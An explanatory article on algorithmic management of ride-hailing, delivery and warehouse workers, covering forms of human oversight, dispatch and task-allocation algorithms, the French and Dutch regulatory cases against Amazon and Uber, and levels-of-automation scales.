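# Autonomy and human oversight in the algorithmic management of platform and warehouse work

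## What algorithmic management is and where humans stand in it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, which human managers used to do. Ride-hailing and food-delivery companies rely on it most, because they match customers with large, scattered workforces that no supervisor meets. Large warehouses use it too, through scanners that employees carry or wear, and researchers have found milder forms in shops, hotels, call centres and factories.

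The term "algorithmic management" dates from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), which used it to describe Uber and Lyft, then new companies. The researchers interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read 128 posts from drivers' forums and 132 of the companies' own blog posts and notices. They defined the term as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions", together with the "surrounding institutional devices" that support them. The institutional devices are easy to overlook, but at Uber and Lyft people chose all of them and could change them. These devices included the minimum acceptance rate, the promotions that guaranteed hourly pay to drivers who accepted most requests, and the company representatives to whom drivers wrote when they thought a penalty unfair, often without getting an answer.

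Lee and colleagues matched three features of the apps with three roles of a human manager. Assigning passengers to drivers filled the decisional role, the map of areas with raised prices filled the informational role, and star ratings and acceptance rates filled the evaluative role. With these features, a few managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

In *Algorithmic Management*, a working paper for the European Commission, Wood (2021) distinguishes algorithmic management from "management's use of algorithms", which goes back at least to the nineteenth century. A manager might consult a spreadsheet of last month's sales and then write the rota, whereas software that writes the rota and sends it to staff has taken over part of the manager's job. Wood admits that the line is blurry, and draws it by asking whether managers must keep using their own judgement for the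 system to work, or whether it runs unless one of them steps in.

Algorithmic management can use simple software. Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from the EU agency that studies working conditions, includes fixed rules as well as machine learning in the term. It gives the example of a rule that sends a worker a request whenever the worker is within a mile of the client.

Research on algorithmic management has focused mostly on platforms and warehouses. In 2021 Wood knew of no large representative study, only qualitative case studies, most of them of platforms. Wood's later essay, also titled *Algorithmic Management* (2024), cites a representative survey of Spain and Germany in which scheduling was the most common use, but finds that field research outside platform work is still mostly about warehouses. So the best-described systems are probably the most automated ones, and a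 typical employer's software may be much less automated.

### Direction, evaluation and discipline

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research across several disciplines, gives the usual breakdown of what these systems do. It takes three functions from Edwards's 1979 account of how employers and workers contest control of the workplace, and identifies two mechanisms for each. Employers use these systems to direct workers by recommending and restricting, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

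Direction means specifying what a worker has to do, in what order, within what time and how accurately. Uber and Lyft drivers in the 2015 study had 15 seconds to accept each trip request. They could not choose among passengers, and could refuse a request only by letting the time run out. In Amazon's warehouses, products are shelved in no order that a person could learn, so pickers depend on a handheld scanner. The studies Wood reviews describe a device that shows the next item, the route to it, its place on the shelf and the time allowed, usually around a minute.

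Evaluation means checking the work, correcting mistakes and identifying those who perform poorly. Foodora, a delivery platform, ranked its German riders by a weighted formula that Wood reproduces from a 2018 study: weekend evening shifts counted for 30 per cent, average weekly hours and no-shows for 25 per cent each, deviation in hourly orders for 10, and late log-ins and length of experience for 5 each. Most of the formula measures when riders make themselves available, and very little of it concerns how well they deliver food. Warehouses use the pick rate, the number of items a worker collects per hour, which the scanner records and the software compares with a target. Managers at an Italian Amazon warehouse could also see when each worker had gone to the bathroom.

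Discipline covers punishment and reward. Deliveroo riders in the top category could book shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday, while those in the lowest had to wait until 5 p.m., when the good shifts might be gone. Platforms also use a harsher form, deactivation, which blocks a worker's account temporarily or permanently. At one British warehouse, workers got a text message on the morning of a shift that confirmed or cancelled it based on the previous day's productivity.

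In practice the functions overlap. The score that evaluates a rider on Sunday determines which shifts the rider can book on Monday, so a rider can be punished without anyone making a separate decision to do it.

### What each kind of system leaves to a person

A recommendation engine proposes an option, and a person decides whether to adopt it. Percolata, a scheduling product that around 40 retailers reportedly used, predicts demand for every 15-minute slot of the day and can assign staff to match. According to the company, store managers often leave the automatic scheduling off and consult the forecasts while writing the rota themselves. A setting can therefore determine whether the same forecast is used as advice or as an order. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) treats carrying out a suggestion automatically as a separate organisational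 choice.

Software can constrain workers even when it only gives advice. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that expected its salespeople to follow software recommendations about which customers to approach. The salespeople could not see what the recommendations were based on, often disagreed with them, and only pretended to comply. The company eventually fired many of them.

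A dispatch system matches incoming jobs to particular workers in real time. It leaves no individual match for a manager to make. The remaining choice goes to the worker, and it is a thin one. One driver in the 2015 study explained that the map was zoomed in so far that he could not tell, in the seconds he had, whether he wanted to go there. (At Deliveroo and Foodora the word "dispatcher" means a human employee who watches riders and orders and sorts out problems, so the software and the person are easy to mix up.)

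A task allocator assigns an on-site employee's next task, such as picking a particular item by a set route. The worker isn't given the option to decline. Exceptions go to a supervisor. At one large warehouse, for example, the software alerted a manager when a worker's score was consistently lower than expected.

The labels describe individual functions better than whole companies. Uber has run a system that dispatches rides and, according to Kellogg and colleagues, has also used data on braking and acceleration to recommend that drivers take a rest. The second use is a recommendation engine aimed at the worker.

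### Which human

At least six people may be "the human" in such a system, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Person | What the person decides | Contact with an individual worker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Which data the software uses and how it weighs them | None |
| Operations manager | Targets, thresholds, how much to automate | Rare |
| Shift supervisor | What to do about a worker whom the software has flagged | Direct, usually with the software's figures in hand |
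| Case reviewer | Whether a sanction should take effect or stand | Direct, often through a file |
| Customer who rates | A score for one trip or delivery | One encounter |
| Worker | Whether to accept a job, work around the system or contest a sanction | Their own case |

Designers gain control over decisions as the other people involved lose it. Jarrahi and colleagues argue that when a company delegates a decision fully to software, the most important point for managers to intervene is during the system's design and development. A supervisor can work right beside the workers and still decide little. At a British Amazon warehouse, software ranked the workers and human managers told the lowest-ranked tenth to speed up. Another British study, which Wood quotes, concluded that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics".

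Customers are the most unusual entry in the table. Their ratings directly affect workers' evaluations and sometimes lead to dismissal, yet Kellogg and colleagues point out that customers may not have to answer for a rating as a manager does for an appraisal. In the 2015 study, passengers considered themselves lenient, but drivers suspected them of giving lower ratings because of traffic jams, high fares and faulty navigation.

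Claims about oversight often switch from one of these people to another. If a platform blocks a driver's account because the driver's average rating fell below a threshold, and the company states that humans are involved in such decisions, the statement could be true because engineers wrote the rule, an operations manager picked the threshold, passengers gave the ratings, or an employee looked at this driver's record and judged the block fair. The driver is likely to understand it to mean only the last of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator in monitoring. That description excludes the passengers and any engineer who stopped working on the system after writing the code.

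An employer can hide an operations manager's role by attributing a decision to the algorithm, just as it can hide the lack of a reviewer by saying a human was involved. Kellogg and colleagues warn that employers who present a system as fully automated may be playing down their own part in calibrating and intervening in it, which leaves workers unsure whom to complain to.

### Approval, supervision and review

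Once it is clear which person a claim refers to, we need to establish when that person acts. Researchers who studied Uber in the United States in 2016 found that drivers had to keep an average of around 4.6 out of 5 over their last 500 rated trips. Suppose the driver with the low rating is at 4.5.

Under human approval (often called "human in the loop"), the software flags the driver and the account stays open until an employee agrees to block it. Under human supervision ("human on the loop"), the software blocks the account on its own while an employee watches the blocks and can stop or undo one. Under human review, an employee re-examines a block that has already taken effect, usually because the driver has contested it.

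If the employee does nothing, the driver keeps working under approval but stays blocked under supervision or review. Supervision and review differ in who has to notice a mistake. A supervisor is supposed to spot it unprompted, while review normally starts with the driver, who has to know that a complaint is possible, make one, and go without the income in the meantime.

The name given to an arrangement does not always match how it works. Drivers in the American studies had no right to appeal a deactivation, but they could ask Uber to look at it again, which is review. When former drivers in Britain brought a legal claim over what they described as automated firing, Uber said a human had manually reviewed the accounts before deactivation. A check at that stage would be approval, whatever Uber called it, but when Wood wrote in 2021 Uber had not yet disclosed evidence of how the checks worked.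 At one American Amazon warehouse, software reportedly generated dismissals for low productivity without any input from supervisors. Managers could intervene, which amounts to supervision at most, and only if someone was watching.

A decision can still count as automated when a human is involved. *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists as a myth the idea that human supervision means a decision is not automated. In online content moderation, EU rules bring in qualified staff after a decision that software may have made, and Verfassungsblog (2025) discusses whether their presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

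The timing of the review does not settle that question. An employee who approves every flag in two seconds acts before the block but has no real influence on the outcome, so the involvement exists only on paper. This is called rubber-stamping. A slow, well-informed review after the block may help the driver far more. Wagner and colleagues (2025) suggest more useful questions, such as what options the person has, what data they see and whether they have enough time to decide. For the driver at 4.5, it matters whether the employee can see that a run of bad ratings came from one night of drunk passengers, and whether they can leave the account open without having to justify it to a manager. The EDPS (2026) likewise advises that the effectiveness of oversight depends on how an organisation designs and implements it, and adds that riskier processing needs more formal and robust oversight.

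### Whose autonomy

A system's autonomy is the extent to which it is designed to operate without human involvement. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the word this way when it describes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that make decisions "with minimal human involvement". A system can be highly autonomous even if it only does one thing, such as offering rides to nearby drivers, as long as no employee has to be involved.

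Much of the labour literature instead uses "autonomy" to mean the worker's freedom to decide how, when and in what order to work. Kellogg and colleagues write of workers who defend their autonomy against tighter control. Courts use the word this way too. Eurofound reports that rulings in France, Italy and Spain cited platform workers' lack of genuine autonomy when classing them as employees, while courts in Sweden and Hungary relied on the workers' perceived autonomy to reach the opposite result. Wood's paper uses both senses. It describes software that schedules staff "autonomously" and factory workers left with "very little autonomy" over the order of their tasks.

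In these cases, more autonomy for the software does not mean less for the worker. Platforms need less human input than warehouses do, yet a driver can still log off, choose a neighbourhood or let a request lapse, though doing so has drawbacks. Supervisors step in more often in warehouse systems, but pickers have less room to ignore an instruction. Freelancers who work remotely through online platforms described a sense of freedom, because customers rate them only after the job is done and nobody supervises them while they work. Many of the same freelancers worked long, intense hours for fear of a bad rating. A finding that workers feel free is therefore weak evidence of how much a human oversees the software, and adding a human reviewer need not give workers more discretion.

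## How dispatchers and task allocators reach a decision

How closely a person can oversee a decision depends partly on how the software reaches it. A ride-hailing platform matches drivers with riders in seconds, and no employee could check the calculation while it runs. Warehouse software assigns workers one item at a time, and a supervisor may receive its record of each worker within the hour or at the end of the week.

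### Matching riders and drivers in batches

Platforms can dispatch cars by holding requests for a few seconds and matching them to drivers as a batch. This avoids a problem with sending each rider the nearest free driver in the order requests arrive. When requests come close together, the driver nearest to one rider may be the only driver near the next.

Suppose two riders ask for a car within the same few seconds, rider 1 just before rider 2, and two drivers are free. The software first estimates how many minutes each driver would need to reach each rider.

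| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver B | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

If the software serves rider 1 first with the nearest driver, driver A reaches her in 2 minutes. Only driver B is then free for rider 2, who waits 9 minutes, so the two waits total 11 minutes. If the software considers both riders together, it also evaluates sending A to rider 2 (3 minutes) and B to rider 1 (4 minutes). It chooses this assignment because the total is only 7 minutes. Rider 1 then waits 4 minutes instead of 2, and rider 2 waits 3 minutes instead of 9.

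Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Write c(i, j) for the cost of sending driver i to rider j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if the software makes that match and 0 if it doesn't. The software looks for the values of x that minimise

Σ c(i, j) · x(i, j)

while giving each driver at most one rider and each rider at most one driver. Ten drivers and ten riders can pair off in 3,628,800 ways, but standard algorithms find the cheapest pairing without trying them all.

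Engineers have to add something to this formula, because its value is lowest, at zero, when nobody is matched. They can require the software to make as many matches as possible, or add a penalty for each rider left waiting. They can also cap the pickup time. With an 8-minute cap in the example, the first-come method would leave rider 2 without a car, while the batch method would still serve both riders.

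The length of the batch window is another choice. If requests arrive evenly, a five-second window delays the average rider by two and a half seconds, which is very little compared with the four minutes the two riders save between them. A longer window gives the software more pairs to choose from but makes everyone wait longer. Any window will miss some useful pairs. For example, if rider 2 had asked just after the window closed, A would already have been on the way to rider 1.

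The software's match is only an offer until the driver accepts it, which Uber and Lyft drivers in the 2015 interviews had 15 seconds to do. If a driver declines or lets the time run out, the rider can go into the next batch. Platforms can also penalise refusals through rules that are separate from the matching calculation and as simple as a timed logout. Wood cites an ethnography of Uber in Britain in which drivers had to accept 80 per cent of the trips they were offered, and the app logged them out for ten minutes if they did not accept one. He also cites American research which found that platforms withheld the fare and the destination, so drivers could not tell which offers were worth declining.

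People tend to step in when a delivery goes off plan, and software may determine when that is. Foodora's app in Germany told riders to contact a human dispatcher if an order took longer than the calculated time, if they were slow to accept it, or if they spent too long at the restaurant. Food-delivery riders in Australia got a call or text message when they headed in the wrong direction. Wood takes the German findings as a sign that software may rarely take over a manager's functions completely. That seems right for the delivery as a whole, but sorting out problems is very different from approving each match before it reaches a rider.

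### Scoring where the driver ends up

Matching by pickup time ignores what happens after the trip. A driver who takes someone to a quiet suburb at midnight may wait an hour for the next passenger, while a trip of the same length to a railway station might lead straight to another. Learned dispatch adds an estimate of the driver's prospects after the trip to the score of each driver-passenger pair. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow them.

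The estimate comes from a value function, V(s). Here s is a driver's situation, in the simplest case a place and a time of day, and V(s) is the amount that a driver in that situation can expect to earn from then on:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Each r stands for the earnings in one period, E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later earnings count for a little less. In the textbook version, the score of a match is the fare plus the value of the place where the trip ends, minus the value of the place the driver leaves:

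score = r + γ^k · V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the fare, s′ is the driver's situation at the drop-off and k is the number of periods the trip takes. The formula subtracts V(s) because a driver who gets no match keeps the chance of a better one. A negative score means that the driver would probably earn more by waiting.

For example, a driver might expect to earn €40 over the rest of the evening from where she is now. One rider would pay €12 for a trip to a suburb, where she could expect to earn €25 more. Another would pay €10 for a trip to the station, where she could expect to earn €34 more. Ignoring γ, the suburb trip scores 12 + 25 − 40 = −3 and the station trip scores 10 + 34 − 40 = 4. Software that ranked trips by fare alone would send her to the suburb. To match a whole batch, the software solves the same assignment problem as before, but maximizes the total score instead of minimizing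 total pickup time.

Engineers do not type in the values. The software starts with rough ones and corrects them after each trip:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γ^k · V(s′) − V(s) ]

This is a temporal-difference update, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how far each trip moves the estimate. If the driver takes the station trip and α is 0.1, the value of the place where she started rises from €40 to €40.40. The expression in brackets equals the score, so a trip that turns out better than expected slightly raises the estimated value of its starting point.

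DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, has put a system of this kind into service. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes software that learns from live trip requests and assignments, without prior training on historical data. Rewards vary widely between trips, so the software smooths them before learning from them. It also adjusts the learning rate for each situation according to how often drivers encounter it and how large the correction is. DiDi's matching score is more elaborate than the textbook one, with several components that the software puts on a common scale and reweights as conditions change.

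DiDi compared the new system with its existing one in A/B tests. The new system raised total driver income by a little over 1.3 per cent, and also increased the share of trips completed and how often drivers answered requests. The paper claims these advantages for larger cities, perhaps because a busy market gives the software more pairs to choose from. DiDi then made the system its main dispatch method in one major international city. A statistical estimate after the launch put the gains on some measures at up to 5.3 per cent.

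Dispatch systems are hard to test fairly. If half of a city's drivers get the new method and half get the old one, both halves compete for the same riders, so one group's gain may be the other's loss. Lyft instead used switchback tests, which alternate between the two methods across a whole market and compare the periods. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, report weeks of such tests in most of Lyft's markets. Their system estimates drivers' future earnings and updates the estimates in real time. They credit it with serving millions of additional riders a year and adding more than $30 million in annual revenue. Lyft adopted it everywhere in 2021.

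Both companies evaluated their own products, and the headline results describe whole markets. Total driver income can rise while some drivers earn less. At DiDi, at least, the percentage gains are also modest, which suggests that the older methods already performed nearly as well. Both deployments are several years old, and either company may have changed its system since.

The real-time learning probably matters more for oversight than the size of the gain. An engineer can inspect the values at any moment, but the values in use on a Friday night partly reflect that night's trips, and nobody has time to approve them before they affect the next batch.

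### From a scan to a supervisor's screen

A warehouse task allocator needs a record of where everything is. At the Amazon warehouses in the studies that Wood reviews, workers scan a product's location when they shelve it.

When assigning an item to a picker, the software takes into account how far away each worker is and whether other workers would be in the way. The picker follows the route on the handheld device, then scans the item and the box it goes into, and the device confirms the placement. Once the trolley is full or the shift is over, another worker gets instructions for sorting the contents. The calculation is similar to matching drivers with riders, with walking in place of driving, except that the picker is given an instruction rather than the offer a driver would get.

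The same scans produce the worker's pick rate, which is the number of items divided by time. The hard part is deciding which time to count. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on Amazon's French warehouses, explains that scanners can track "direct" tasks such as storing products but cannot fully track "indirect" ones, such as moving bins, checking for errors or training a new colleague.

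Suppose the target is 80 items an hour, and a worker picks 300 items in four hours but spends half an hour of that time moving bins. Over the full four hours the rate is 75, which is below the target. Over the three and a half hours of picking it is almost 86. The software alerts a supervisor unless it has a record of the half hour as an indirect task.

Such errors do happen. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers, observing their online communities and interviewing 16 of them. They found discrepancies between the labour the system tracked and the labour workers put in, which people had to step in to resolve. The sample is too small to establish how common these discrepancies are, but the study does show that a rate that looks exact can misrepresent a person's work. Earlier warehouse research that Cheon and Erickson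 cite found that managers based sanctions and dismissals on such scores.

Supervisors can also use the data for milder measures, such as coaching someone who is struggling or moving people to another task. Amazon says that when orders peak, its systems adjust the workload between teams, so employees who normally store products or pick orders might help with packing.

### The Amazon France Logistique case

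A French case describes some of these alerts in detail. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large warehouses in the country, €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) sets out three indicators that it considered illegal:

- The "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error when an employee scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
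- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

According to Wolters Kluwer, Amazon said it tracked 43 quality indicators through the scanners. The fast-scan tool also let supervisors see the time of each scan, the number of items in the last hour and any interruptions.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify a scanner system, but objected to the system's precision because an employee might have to explain even a very short pause. It also objected to Amazon keeping every employee's data and indicators for 31 days. It argued that supervisors could already use real-time data to help or reassign someone, and that weekly totals would be enough for everything else, including weekly assessments.

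Amazon replied that the fast-scan signal was meant to ensure that employees checked items properly, and that the idle-time signal helped it find problems in the supply chain. According to an AFP report carried by SecurityWeek, Amazon nevertheless promised to stop the tool from signalling handling speeds and to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30.

Amazon also appealed. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held all three indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, as the trade publication PPC Land reported in *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The court found that the fast-scan signal served to catch handling errors and did not dictate how fast people worked. It also found that the idle-time signal appeared only after a long gap and did not govern legal breaks. It interpreted the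 latency indicator more narrowly than the CNIL had, as a check on the minutes just before and after scheduled breaks. The court upheld the finding on the 31 days of storage, citing "serious negligence".

The arithmetic supports the court on the fast-scan signal. An employee who scanned an item every 1.25 seconds would scan 2,880 an hour, so the threshold catches isolated bursts and does not limit anyone's average pace in practice. Idle time is less clear-cut. The court and the CNIL agreed on what the software measured but disagreed about how intrusive it is that an employee might be questioned after ten minutes without a scan.

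The CNIL's case against Amazon was about surveillance. It relied on rules about how much data a company may collect and on what grounds, what the company must tell people, and how it must secure the data. The indicators the CNIL described went to supervisors, who could ignore them, and it did not accuse Amazon of letting software punish anyone.

### Rules, optimisers and learned policies

The software in these examples decides using a fixed rule, an optimiser or a policy learned from data. These methods differ in how much people specify in advance.

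| Source of the decision | What people fix in advance | What the software settles case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as an alert after ten idle minutes | What to measure, the threshold and the consequence | Whether this worker has crossed the threshold |
| Optimiser, such as batched matching | The objective, the constraints and the batch window | Which driver gets which rider |
| Learned policy, such as dispatch with a value function | The reward, the learning method and the limits on a match | How much each place and time is worth, and the matches that follow |

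When software applies a fixed rule, people have made almost the whole decision before the case arises. Amazon promised to raise its idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30, which meant changing one number. Anyone who knows the number can work out what the software will do.

An optimiser is less predictable, because each person's result depends on everyone else in the batch. Driver B gets the 4-minute pickup only because A is close to rider 2. People still control the outcome through the objective, often more than they realise. If rider 1 had paid for priority and the company counted each minute of her wait four times, the weighted wait would total 4 × 2 + 9 = 17 under the first-come plan and 4 × 4 + 3 = 19 under the batch plan. The software would then send A to rider 1 and leave rider 2 waiting 9 minutes.

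A learned policy also works out some of the trade-offs for itself. The same request from the same street corner can get a different score a week later, although no engineer has touched the code. People choose what counts as a reward, and that choice is as powerful as an optimiser's objective, but they do not choose the value of the station at 11 p.m. (None of this software draws up its own series of steps toward a goal, as a language-model agent does.)

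The information a worker would need to contest a decision depends on how the software made it. If the software applied a threshold, the worker needs the measurement and the threshold. A driver who suspects that an optimiser keeps giving her the worst trips would need records of the other drivers and riders in each batch. If the software used a learned policy, she would also need the values it held at the time. A reviewer would need the same records and would have to understand them.

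Real systems combine these methods. Wood describes Amazon-branded delivery vans with AI cameras that tell the driver to take a 15-minute break after recording a yawn. Detecting a yawn on video is the sort of task that needs a model trained on data. The instruction to take a break is a fixed rule, and a person chose the length of the break.

A learned policy is harder to build and explain than a threshold, but that does not make it more autonomous, because a company can choose whether an employee makes the final decision after any of these calculations. The store managers who wrote their own rotas from Percolata's forecasts still made the decisions themselves. By contrast, one British parcel-delivery app in Wood's review could withhold a worker's automatic payment if the worker logged out before finishing all the deliveries, a rule that needs only a single condition in the code.

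In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions and deactivations of drivers in Europe, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The regulator said that a computer had permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber is appealing. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber also says it stopped deactivating drivers over ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

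The dispute is about whether a person was involved, regardless of how complex the software is. A program can identify a driver with a low rating by calculating an average and comparing it with a cut-off. If the regulator is right, some drivers lost their income from Uber because of that comparison, without an employee looking at their cases. A more complex dispatch system, which learns from every trip in a city, may decide only which passenger to offer a driver next. Courts have had to consider whether even that decision affects drivers significantly.

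## Levels of automation applied to managing workers

People can take part in a decision to very different degrees, although human involvement is a yes-or-no matter in the dispute between Uber and the Dutch regulator. Engineers describe the degree of involvement with levels of automation, which are steps on a scale of how a human and a machine divide a decision and its execution. Wood has adapted one of these scales to management.

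### From undersea robots to self-driving cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. The usual wording of its ten levels comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that wording and applies it to a driver whose average rating of 4.5 is below a platform's cut-off.

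| Level | What the computer does | What happens to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An employee reads the ratings and decides |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Software lists a warning, a course, suspension and removal |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Software lists a warning and suspension |
| 4 | Suggests one | Software recommends suspension, and an employee decides and acts |
| 5 | Acts if a human approves | Software suspends the account once an employee agrees |
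| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | Software suspends the account tomorrow unless an employee objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a human | Software suspends the account and notifies an employee |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a human only if asked | An employee finds out only by looking the driver up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a human only if it decides to | Software notifies an employee about some suspensions and not others |
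| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Software suspends the account whatever an employee does |

Human approval corresponds to level 5. Human supervision fits level 6, where the employee can object before a deadline, and level 7, where the employee is told about the suspension afterwards. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether the employee finds out. The levels don't measure how easily the employee can lift the suspension, so a platform could be at level 7 whether it has a good appeals desk or none.

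Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four stages and graded the automation of each separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Percolata, the shop-scheduling product, automatically collects data from shop sensors, past sales, weather forecasts and public holidays, and uses them to forecast demand. If the store manager then writes the rota, automation is high for the first two stages but low for the last two, so a single grade for the whole product would be misleading. An automatic rating cut-off, by contrast, is highly automated at all four stages.

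Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Critics complained that Sheridan and Verplank's scale gave designers no guidance, but according to Sheridan's book, the two had not intended it to. Lists of levels still ended up in design guidance, including the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard.

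In 2014 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) published a scale for self-driving vehicles. A level 0 car has no automation. At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver has to take over when prompted. A level 4 car is also limited to certain conditions but doesn't need anyone to take over, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

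Level 3 is awkward because the driver may have stopped paying attention by the time they have to take over. Robohub's *Split second decisions*, an article about such handovers, says that drivers are clearly liable for a crash at level 2 and carmakers will be at level 4, and treats level 3 as the difficult case. Some engineers would avoid handovers by having the car and the driver steer together. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) debates the pitfalls of each approach. Warehouse software also hands over to a person when it alerts a supervisor to a slow worker, and the supervisor may know little about the shift beyond what the alert contains.

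### Wood's five levels

Wood adapted the SAE scale in 2021 to separate software that helps managers from software that does their job.

| Level | What is left to managers | Test that separates it from the level before |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | They must keep using their own judgement to review, ignore or overrule the software | (lowest level) |
| Partial automation | They can step in if they choose | Does the system work without a manager's input? |
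| Conditional automation | They respond when the system asks them to | Does the system direct, evaluate and discipline workers all at once? |
| High automation | They can step in but never have to | Can the system act without needing a manager to intervene? |
| Full automation | Nothing | Would it be impossible for a manager to intervene, even if they wanted to? |

Wood reserves the term "algorithmic management" for the top three levels. The planning software at a Siemens factory in Britain tells workers what to make and the exact order of the steps. It would probably count as partial automation, since Wood describes it as directing workers but not evaluating or punishing them.

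Most of the tests concern how much the system depends on managers, but the test for conditional automation concerns how many functions the software covers. If a company's software dismisses workers without anyone's agreement while human managers assign and assess the work, the company can't get past partial automation, because its software handles only discipline. A warehouse whose software covers all three functions would rank higher, even if it needed a supervisor to issue every warning. The SAE scale also counts functions, but at the bottom, where it separates a car that controls steering or speed from one that controls both. Wood moved that step to the middle, which makes his scale harder to read as a measure of human involvement.

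Wood finds that only ride-hailing, delivery and logistics companies have combined all three functions. He places Amazon's warehouses and other logistics operations near conditional automation, because their software prompts managers to intervene at critical moments and needs their input to function. Uber, Uber Eats, Deliveroo and Foodora are "arguably" closer to high automation, since their systems seem able to run without managers, although managers can review and overrule decisions. No company has reached full automation, and Wood doubts it will ever be practical without artificial general intelligence.

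His evidence is strongest for evaluation, where platforms average customers' ratings and scanners count items without a manager's help. Software that directs workers entirely by itself seems rare. The level of automation varies most for discipline. Platforms automatically blocked low-rated drivers, according to the American studies, but in warehouses a manager usually delivers the punishment. A worker in one British study described a temp-agency supervisor who showed slow workers a printout of their pick rate for the last half hour and told anyone below about 90 per cent to work harder.

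The delivery platforms fit their place on the scale less well than Uber does. Foodora's app told riders to contact a dispatcher when an order ran late. This is a request for human intervention, which points to conditional automation by Wood's test. Wood is more cautious in his 2024 essay, where he calls ride-hailing platforms rare examples of high automation, puts most other cases at the conditional level, and notes that researchers have documented the work of managers and supervisors in delivery. He also describes scheduling tools as conditional on managers' input. A tool that only schedules staff would not meet his 2021 requirement of combining three functions, so he seems to have relaxed that requirement.

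Managers may remain involved for legal as well as technical reasons. Wood points out that EU and British law restricts significant decisions made without meaningful human input. A company's level of automation may therefore partly reflect legal advice, and could change without any improvement in the software.

Later researchers agree that conventional employers are far from the top of the scale. *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*, a framework published by the European Commission's research centre, calls full automation of management impossible in regular workplaces. Krzywdzinski and colleagues (2024), in *Between control and participation*, find "narrow limits" to automating management decisions in conventional companies compared with platforms. They studied how companies set goals for a system and produced and used its data, and found that managers,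 engineers, data scientists, workers and workers' representatives negotiated throughout. Their findings suggest that a workplace's level of automation depends partly on bargaining.

Some researchers include a high level of automation in their definition of algorithmic management. Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design*, define it as learning algorithms that coordinate and control workers without the explicit involvement of human managers. Wood's conditional systems would fall outside that definition, yet Röttgen and colleagues name warehouse logistics as one of the main places where companies use algorithmic management. Two papers that use the term may therefore describe systems with different levels of automation.

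Researchers now apply such scales to AI agents as well. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) trace their development from Sheridan and Verplank through the SAE levels to a scale of five user roles.

### Eight decisions graded separately

A company makes many kinds of decision about its workers, and they can be at different levels. Grading them one at a time means leaving out Wood's test of how many functions the software combines, since a single decision involves only one. The other tests still work:

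- Assistance means that a person makes the decision with the software's information to hand.
- Conditional means that the software raises the case but needs a person to act on it.
- High means that the decision takes effect unless someone steps in.
- Full means that nobody could step in.

The grades below are inferences from the studies that Wood reviews and from the dispute over Uber's deactivations.

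| Decision | What the software does | What staff do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform: job offer | Chooses a driver and sends the offer | Set the matching rules | High |
| Platform: price | Calculates a maximum fare | Set the formula | High |
| Platform: rating-based suspension | Compares the rating with a cut-off and blocks the account | Review the block if the driver asks | High |
| Platform: permanent removal | Identifies the driver, and may also remove the account | Agree beforehand, according to Uber | Disputed: conditional or high |
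| Warehouse: next pick | Chooses the item and the route | Handle exceptions | High |
| Warehouse: rate target | Supplies earlier pick rates | Probably choose the target | Probably assistance |
| Warehouse: written warning | Alerts a supervisor to a low score | Decide whether to warn the worker | Conditional |
| Warehouse: dismissal | Scores and ranks workers | Usually make or confirm the decision | Usually conditional |

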